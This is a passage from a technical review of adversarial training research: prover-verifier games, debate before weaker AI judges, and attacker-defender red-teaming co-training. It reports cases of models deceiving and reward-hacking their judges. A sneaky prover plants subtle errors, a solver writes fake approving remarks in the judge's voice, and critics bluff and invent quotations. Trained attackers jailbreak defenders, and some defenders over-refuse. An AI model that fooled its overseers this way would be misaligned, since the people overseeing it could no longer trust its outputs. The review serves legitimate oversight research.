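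In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more demanding version in which the prover was trained to search for the verifier's errors. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and worked on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier trained first, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and then stayed fixed while the prover trained in its helpful and sneaky roles. Both models were reset to their original weights before the next round, so only the solutions from earlier provers carried over.

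Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores, after subtracting their average, are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The two below-average solutions each earn a reward of −1, whether or not they are correct. If the first solution is correct and the second is incorrect, they earn 1.5 and −0.5 in the helpful role, and −1.5 and 0.5 in the sneaky role.

Under this rule, a correct but unconvincing solution can earn less reward than a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles under that reward, so the verifier could learn which role had written a solution without learning to check it. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout that training. With the reward they preferred, the classifier did little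 better than chance by the last round.

The repairs worked, at least against the attacks tested. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Its early solutions were full of obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks, while later ones tended to contain a single small error, such as the wrong number of days in November.

### Tests with people in a hurry

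The verifier was meant to stand in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, allowing at most 45 seconds per solution. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first examined a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these heavily optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, even though the prover was now much better at mathematics.

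That is good evidence that writing for a small verifier also helped people, who never took part in the training. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker, because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. In both studies, the time limit made people weak verifiers. Given a few minutes, most adults could check a school mathematics problem, but not a proof beyond their understanding.

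### What legibility costs

OpenAI reports that training the prover to be clear as well as correct improved its accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Without such pressure, stronger models do not necessarily reason in ways weaker ones can use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer openings of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models and measured how well they then answered. Traces from leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure.

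Separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested, may avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only for correctness and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, while in its sneaky role it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. In theory, at equilibrium, the verifier accepts a faithful translation exactly when the solver's answer is correct.

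On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The translator needs only to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is little evidence that anyone can check its explanations. The ordinary prover also could not work through the problem before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another cause of its low accuracy.

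They ran no tests with people, and one of their own examples is discouraging. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The translator's final version works out 126 for today and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version goes through the same steps and answers 126. To tell which answer is right, a checker has to do the addition that both solutions leave out.

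Even a complete translation would be limited as a safety measure, because it lets someone check an answer but might not reveal how the solver arrived at it. But training the solver's own reasoning to satisfy a verifier could teach the solver to hide things in that reasoning, a risk that Kirchner and colleagues raise. Keeping the translation separate from the solver's reasoning therefore seems a reasonable trade when only the answer matters.

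### Why an equal verifier did worse than a smaller one

The original experiment also varied the verifier's size, which makes it one of the few direct tests of whether the components should be evenly matched. Kirchner and colleagues measured each model's size by the computing power used in its initial training.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (1/10,000) | Training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
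| 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸ (1/1,000 to about 1/63) | Training worked, with much the same course at each size |
| 10⁰ (equal) | The verifier did not become more robust, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow |

Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against verifiers saved from five rounds. Each attacker either played only the sneaky role or was rewarded for convincing the verifier. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

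A similar pattern appeared when the prover had no assigned roles and was simply rewarded for convincing the verifier, which was retrained after each collapse. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most from the retraining. Smaller verifiers and the one with as much compute as the prover benefited less.

One proposed explanation for the lower edge is that a verifier may be too limited to check the solutions, however much it trains. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from a test of already trained models. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the answers of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on very hard exam questions. The answers rated high-confidence after this questioning were right 15.2 per cent of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest. Haiku challenged what it partly recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate, so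 its approval was misleading.

To explain the upper edge, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This is plausible but incomplete, since one might expect a prover a thousand times larger than its verifier to predict those mistakes as well. If the explanation is right, resemblance must matter more than the prover's strength, and an equally large verifier from another family might do better. Nobody has tested this here, and Zhou's results give some reason to doubt it, because answers that fooled one family of judges also fooled others.

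Kirchner and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the extreme verifier sizes may have failed because of poorly chosen training settings. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same mix for the other sizes. Both edges of the range that worked are also uncertain, and the upper one could lie anywhere between 1/63 of the prover's compute and equal compute.

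The best results came from verifiers that were far weaker than the prover, and matching the two in strength made results worse. The small verifiers had a supply of correct labels, which let each round of training repair the errors that the previous prover had exploited.

The experiment does not show whether the ratio or the verifier's own ability matters, because it varied only the verifier's size. If the ratio matters, giving the prover ten times as much compute would move a verifier from 1/1,000 of the prover's compute to 1/10,000, outside the workable range, unless the verifier grew too. If the verifier only has to be good enough to follow the subject, it could stay the same size while the prover grew, as long as the problems did not get harder. The second possibility would be much better for human checkers, who cannot be scaled up.

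## Experiments that train debaters before a weaker judge

Kirchner and colleagues kept their verifier useful by retraining it on problems with known answers. Debate is meant for tasks where nobody has those answers, so the judge usually isn't retrained, and its only protection from being misled is an opponent with a reason to expose mistakes. That protection is uncertain, because the opponent is also rewarded for persuading the judge and may learn to do so dishonestly.

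### Three measures that can come apart

Debate experiments report three measures of success. The win rate is how often a debater persuades the judge, and training aims to raise it. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is right. Solver accuracy is how often the model that proposes answers gets them right. Solver accuracy matters most to Kenton and colleagues, who would keep only the solver's first answer when the model is deployed and use the critic and any later turns only to improve the training signal.

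In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters debate copies of itself about passages from QuALITY. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only what they quoted from it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, therefore had less information than the debaters but was not weaker in general ability. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

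The debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, also became more persuasive, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge see both sides. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent when it read two consultants' arguments for opposite answers together, and 77 per cent with debate, where each side could reply. The replies added only about 2 of the 9 points. Training against an opponent still seems to have improved how the models argued. Debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the passage, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' gains also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge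 much more reliably than the consultants' did.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned an answer to each side, so their experiment had no solver whose accuracy could rise or fall.

### What a solver learns without a critic

In the 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Kenton and colleagues used half for training and the other half for validation. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

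They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can look high even when the judge is failing, if most answers are correct. Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 85 per cent and its MCC is 0.63. If the solver then learns to be more persuasive, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy would still be 72 per cent, but its MCC would drop to 0.20, while the solver's average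 reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.96.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. The solver used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

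In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which makes the total 704. The solver followed its argument with approving comments that it attributed to the critic and the judge, although no critic took part, and the judge accepted the answer of 128.

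Such tricks spread easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver's reward from the judge rose faster in training and still carried over fairly well to new problems. A solver rewarded for matching the true answers lost much more of its improvement on new problems. The researchers' explanation is that a judge tends to make the same errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A solver could therefore learn tricks on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and use them everywhere.

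### What the critic added

Kenton and colleagues compared the best accuracy that each kind of training reached on the validation problems:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on true answers serves as an approximate ceiling. The critic's share of the distance to that ceiling is

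(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

This percentage is less certain than the 2-point gain. The averages come from three runs without a critic and four with one, but only one run used true answers. If the real ceiling were at the lower end of its interval, the same gain would close about 66 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

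The more important difference came after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off and stayed near its peak with one. The judge's MCC also held up for much longer with a critic. For tasks without reference answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest tracking progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This judge could miss some failures, since the trick that Liu and colleagues' Llama model learned also fooled an outside judge.

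Some of the delay in hacking under debate may come from slower training of the solver. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's answers. The cleanest test would be a run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate.

Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the debaters appear to have stopped improving well before the end. Kenton and colleagues checked for improvement by playing saved versions of each side against slightly older and newer opponents, since the win rate can stay flat while both sides improve. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40 per cent, but neither made consistent progress after that. They saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

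The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the impersonation trick. Some critiques were good. In one problem, the solver found a minimum by setting a quantity to a theoretical lower limit, and the critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that no valid set of numbers reaches that limit. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. Guan and Hou's much smaller models, by contrast, rarely produced arguments good enough for training to build on.

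### When the critic overpowers the judge

Debate achieved these results only with a restriction on the critic. In preliminary runs where the critic dominated with long critiques, the solver's accuracy collapsed. Since both sides shared weights, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

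The critic's advantage over the solver would be harmless if it only raised the solver's standards. It became harmful because length could sway the judge. The most important imbalance was therefore between the critic and the judge, and giving the solver and critic equal ability did not prevent it.

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the text that the judge saw, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. The critic could still reason privately at any length, so the limit restricted its persuasion more than its search for errors.

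Some errors take more than 150 words to explain. If the critic finds one but can't explain it clearly within the limit, the judge may reward a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed. Experiments on competition mathematics may not reveal this problem, since a single bad step is often easy to identify. The problem could be much worse for a long research report.

Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They hope better protocols or stronger judges will allow fuller arguments, but have not yet shown this. A word limit blocks one way to exploit one judge, and a critic trained for longer might find another that works within 50 words.

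Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but its reward was always one minus the solver's, so it usually lost when it confirmed a correct solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution learned the same behaviour.

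Kenton and colleagues do not count every dishonest critique as a failure, because they want the critic to attack as hard as possible so that only sound solutions survive. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. This can work when the judge can check the claims. In one debate, the critic alleged a contradiction in how a correct solution to a logarithm problem handled a special case, and the judge repeated the algebra and rejected the criticism. But the critic also used capital letters, bold text and demands for a particular verdict, which help only if the judge is influenced by them.

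### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To widen the gap further, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. They compared a solver alone, a solver with a critic, and a solver with a critic it could reply to. Each added turn kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and made the solver more accurate.

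The reply made up for much of the judge's lost ability. With it, the solver trained against the weakened judge came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low level does slow learning. With the normal judge, early tests showed no benefit from a reply, since the critique already kept the verdicts fairly reliable.

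The arguments were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed before the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it too used capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the exchange. In one example, the critic vaguely told the judge to look carefully at a derivative, the solver explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. A reply helps in such cases because the critic no longer speaks last and the stronger model can answer a bluff that the judge can't assess.

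Kenton and colleagues also tried starting the solver off badly by instructing it to give convincing wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. With the weakened judge, the solver recovered even when they also told the critic to mislead, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse. They call this a relatively mild test because ignoring a prompt is probably easier than losing a goal acquired in earlier training.

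### Better answers despite worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent one, which found that solver accuracy can improve while the judge gets worse. In that concurrent study, the solver and critic were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With this judge, debate produced a more accurate solver than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on true answers.

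In the version with four turns, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first turn and then denounced it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can still learn from such a judge, as long as correct answers win more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the solver is right 70 per cent of the time, the judge's accuracy is 87 per cent. If the critic then drives those acceptance rates down to 30 and 5 per cent, the judge is right only about half the time, but a correct answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, also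 says that judge accuracy doesn't have to rise for solver accuracy to rise, provided the verdicts are informative on average.

A solver that hacks the judge does more damage, because its wrong answers become at least as likely to win as correct ones. A critic can also disrupt training by getting the judge to reject every answer. Correct and incorrect answers then earn the same reward, so the solver loses its learning signal. That alone would stop the solver improving but wouldn't make it worse, so the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs suggests that the remaining rewards favored wrong answers, or that training the critic damaged the weights it shared with the solver.

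The measures moved in different combinations:

| Experiment | Win rate | Judge's reliability | Solver accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Debater's rose | Rose | Not applicable |
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Solver's rose | Fell | Rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic with word limit | Solver's rose less | Stable for much longer | Rose, then levelled off |
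| Concurrent study, weaker judge and four turns | Critic's high late in training | Fell | Rose |

The concurrent study's results are preliminary because its main comparison uses a single run of each kind. Kenton and colleagues also argue that its problems, from the standard MATH set, were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. Gemini was given harder problems without such a limit, and had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

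Differences in the judge and the rules probably matter too. The concurrent study used a small judge and gave the critic the final turn in its longer debates, both of which favour a critic that bluffs. Kenton and colleagues' critic behaved similarly with their weakened judge. In both studies the critic learned to manipulate a weak judge and the solver improved anyway, so the two disagree less than their headline results suggest.

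### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver, although training it takes a lot of compute and gives it the chance to learn tricks.

Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 without training any model. The tasks were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, and the main set had 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. Sonnet wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and weaker open models judged them. For some tests, Sonnet also wrote 20 replies to each critique.

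The team then simulated stronger debaters by selection. A stronger critic picks the most damaging of *m* critiques, and a stronger solver picks the solution that does best against that critic out of *n*. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best) by their scores, the chance of choosing the one with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2 per cent chance of being picked when *n* is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10, so the team could vary each side's strength separately.

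Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy on the programming problems, while on the grid puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy, but making that critic stronger added almost nothing. Adding a reply to the critique helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

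The stronger critic may have added so little because the critics were useful mainly as a source of several opinions. According to a follow-up comment on the work, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped considerably, but picking the most damaging critique helped little beyond that, except on programming problems with replies.

The effect varied between problems. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by identifying an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. The solver had guessed a formula from one example. A weak critique worked through a network with a centre and two end points, gave the same answer as the formula, 6, and left the solution with a win rate of 59 per cent. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and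 the win rate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step from the centre to the first end and then an average of four to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula but relied on a calculation that was also wrong.

Arcadia's result and Kenton and colleagues' may both be right, because they concern different amounts of optimisation. Choosing the best of 20 solutions separately for each problem is limited to what the original model already writes, and it can't teach the model a habit, such as impersonating the judge, to use on every problem. In a long training run, a solver has time to learn what a frozen critic misses, as Chi and colleagues' student did with a frozen discriminator. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for light optimisation but not for heavy training. Arcadia's sample could also have been too small to show a modest benefit from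 stronger critics, and Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics.

A critic that can learn to classify solutions may still struggle to learn how to guide a judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped gaining reward fairly early, so they trained one separately on fixed solutions, with the true answers available. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn much.

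Tests without training also suggest that some AI judges are hard to correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent but had mixed effects on AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents evidence consistent with the idea that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Kenton and colleagues' separately trained critic shows that this advantage isn't enough if the judge doesn't act on the criticism.

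The scoring rule made the judge's task harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed step doesn't prove the answer wrong. After the critic exposes a mistake, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

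## Experiments that train attacker and defender language models together

A judge in a debate may have to rule on a solution it could not have found itself. In red-teaming, the judge usually has the easier task of deciding whether an answer is harmful. Experiments on attackers and defenders have therefore dealt mostly with the balance between the two models being trained, though the judge's errors also matter.

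### Opposed rewards and harmless requests

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO. The attacker receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt, and the defender answers it. A frozen judge, GPT-4.1, then marks the answer from 0 to 10 in three respects: how well it fits the objective (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The attack reward is

*A* = *a*(*c* + *d*)/200

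so a refusal scores about 0 and a detailed, harmful answer up to 1. The attacker trains to raise *A*, while the defender's reward for the same exchange is 1 − *A*. The models swap turns every ten steps.

Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, to discourage it from refusing everything. On these requests it earns *ad*/100, which is close to zero for a refusal. A defender that refuses every request therefore averages about 0.5, while one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones can approach 1.

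In AdvGRPO, the attacker does not rewrite the harmless requests. In Self-RedTeam, a self-play method by Liu and colleagues, the attacker rewrites some of them to look suspicious and is rewarded if the defender refuses. It is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, since it could otherwise win by changing what the request asks for.

### When one side always wins

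AdvGRPO takes its name from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. Suppose *k* of the *G* attempts in a group succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

each success: √((*G* − *k*)/*k*)

each failure: −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*))

When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failed attempt's is −0.38. A group with equal rewards provides no training signal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected share of groups of size *G* that provide a signal is 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

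| Attacker's success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

The effect resembles the vanishing gradient of a GAN's generator, except that here the winning model loses its training signal too. The defender's reward on harmful requests is one minus the attacker's, so if the attacker's rewards are all equal, the defender's are as well. A defender can get stuck over-refusing for the same reason. If it refuses a harmless request in all eight attempts, that group gives it no training signal towards answering.

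Larger groups help, as the last column shows. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a design with groups of 16, in which the attacker trains for two rounds for each round the defender trains. The defender trains only if at least four successful pairs are available, so it has nothing to learn from if the attacker keeps failing.

AdvGRPO's graded marks also help, because a partial success can outscore a flat refusal. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so one answer marked 0.05 among seven marked 0 gets the same +2.65 advantage as a complete success would. The attacker therefore learns from the 0.05 even if it comes from a quirk of the judge rather than real progress.

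AdvGRPO also rewards the attacking prompt for keeping to its objective, following the assigned strategy and making sense, which helps because the attacker can earn this reward without beating the defender. This may have mattered most for a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that began with success rates of 0 and 0.5 per cent on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The model kept recognising the task as adversarial and censoring itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that stayed on task, and the model overcame this problem after about ten steps, eventually reaching 79.1 and 71.0 per cent. They did not test it without the extra rewards, but with the attack reward alone, nearly every early group would have given it no training signal.

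### A head start for the attacker

When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain this by saying that it is easier to deflect weak attacks than to discover new ones. Their defender, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. The same model was a poor attacker at first, succeeding against GPT-4.1 on 15.8 per cent of AdvBench requests in a single message. Training it alone against GPT-4.1 raised this to 72.5 per cent.

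To measure what such a head start is worth, they ran co-training for 300 steps with three random seeds, with and without it. They then tested each defender on four fixed collections of attack prompts. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Test | Before co-training | Attacker with head start | Attacker from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
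| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

All four averages favour giving the attacker a head start, but the evidence is weak. The gap of 10.3 points on WildJailbreak is about the size of its standard error, and the four tests share the same few runs. The attacker with a head start had also trained for longer. More notably, co-training worked well even without the head start, cutting attack success on WildJailbreak from 85.9 to 32.1 per cent. The defender's early dominance seems to have made the result only somewhat worse and less predictable.

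Making the attacker larger than the defender also helped. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of attacks on the trained defender from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent on HarmBench. Each result comes from a single run. The defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8 per cent instead of 95.6.

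Training appears to be harmed less when the attacker is ahead than when the defender is. A likely reason is that a losing defender can safely refuse, while a losing attacker has to find an attack that works.

Size is a poor guide to which side is ahead, because even a model that is willing to attack has to learn how. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an attacker, after further training had removed its safeguards. In conversations of several turns, it succeeded on 11.6 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 90.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to attack.

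### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, so neither can be larger than the other. Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards. The two roles still didn't stay evenly matched, as the defender started behind and then improved until the judge rated nearly all its answers harmless.

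By their theorem, the game should end at an equilibrium where the defender is safe on every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and a refusal counts as safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the game was at equilibrium.

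The argument assumes the attacker can send any prompt. A trained attacker produces only some prompts, so the defender can reach a stable state and still be unsafe on the others. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one.

The theorem also differs from the game they train in another way. They treat the extra rewards as rules that limit each player, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and write that the guarantee then applies verbatim. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which breaks that rule. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely. Such a defender may exist in theory, but a network has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the attacker's role is to make that hard.

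The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a defender on a fixed set of attacks. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2 to 51.4 per cent with fixed attacks and to 27.2 per cent with self-play. The comparison looked different during training, because the defender facing fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them.

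Self-play alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, dropped from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Mixing ordinary examples into the training raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 37.2 per cent.

### Two models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

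AdvGame also avoids exactly opposed rewards. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. AdvGame's developers think this would make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender fragile. The attacker must instead get the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one, and gibberish counts as neither. This change removes an imbalance without making either model stronger or weaker.

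Paulus and colleagues then altered one part of the method at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, the attack success rates in per cent were:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
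| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO version | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

On these tests, having an attacker that kept pace with the defender mattered less than the judge or the averaging, even though that is the supposed purpose of co-training. In the third row, the attacker learned only to write in the required format, and the defender still got most of the benefit. With averaging, the training examples come from a running average of each model's recent weights, so neither model reacts immediately to the other's latest change. Without it, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded almost six times as often.

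AdvGame's judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When it scored answers one at a time, the rewards looked better during training, but the defender did worse in the tests. A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking in both cases. AdvGRPO needed to guard against a cruder form of reward hacking, so it gives the defender no reward for switching to another alphabet when the request is in English.

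The GRPO version fluctuated heavily, and its defender earned lower rewards. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might fix this. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the GRPO defender was the hardest to attack, with an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 6.4 per cent for the main version. But it answered only 45.6 per cent of the harmless requests written to resemble attacks, compared with 69.9 per cent for the main version, so some of its safety evidently came from refusing too much.

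AdvGRPO, by contrast, stayed stable in every variant Bullwinkel and colleagues ran, even with an untrained attacker or when training switched between the models at every step. GRPO can therefore work for co-training, though nobody has isolated what kept AdvGRPO stable.

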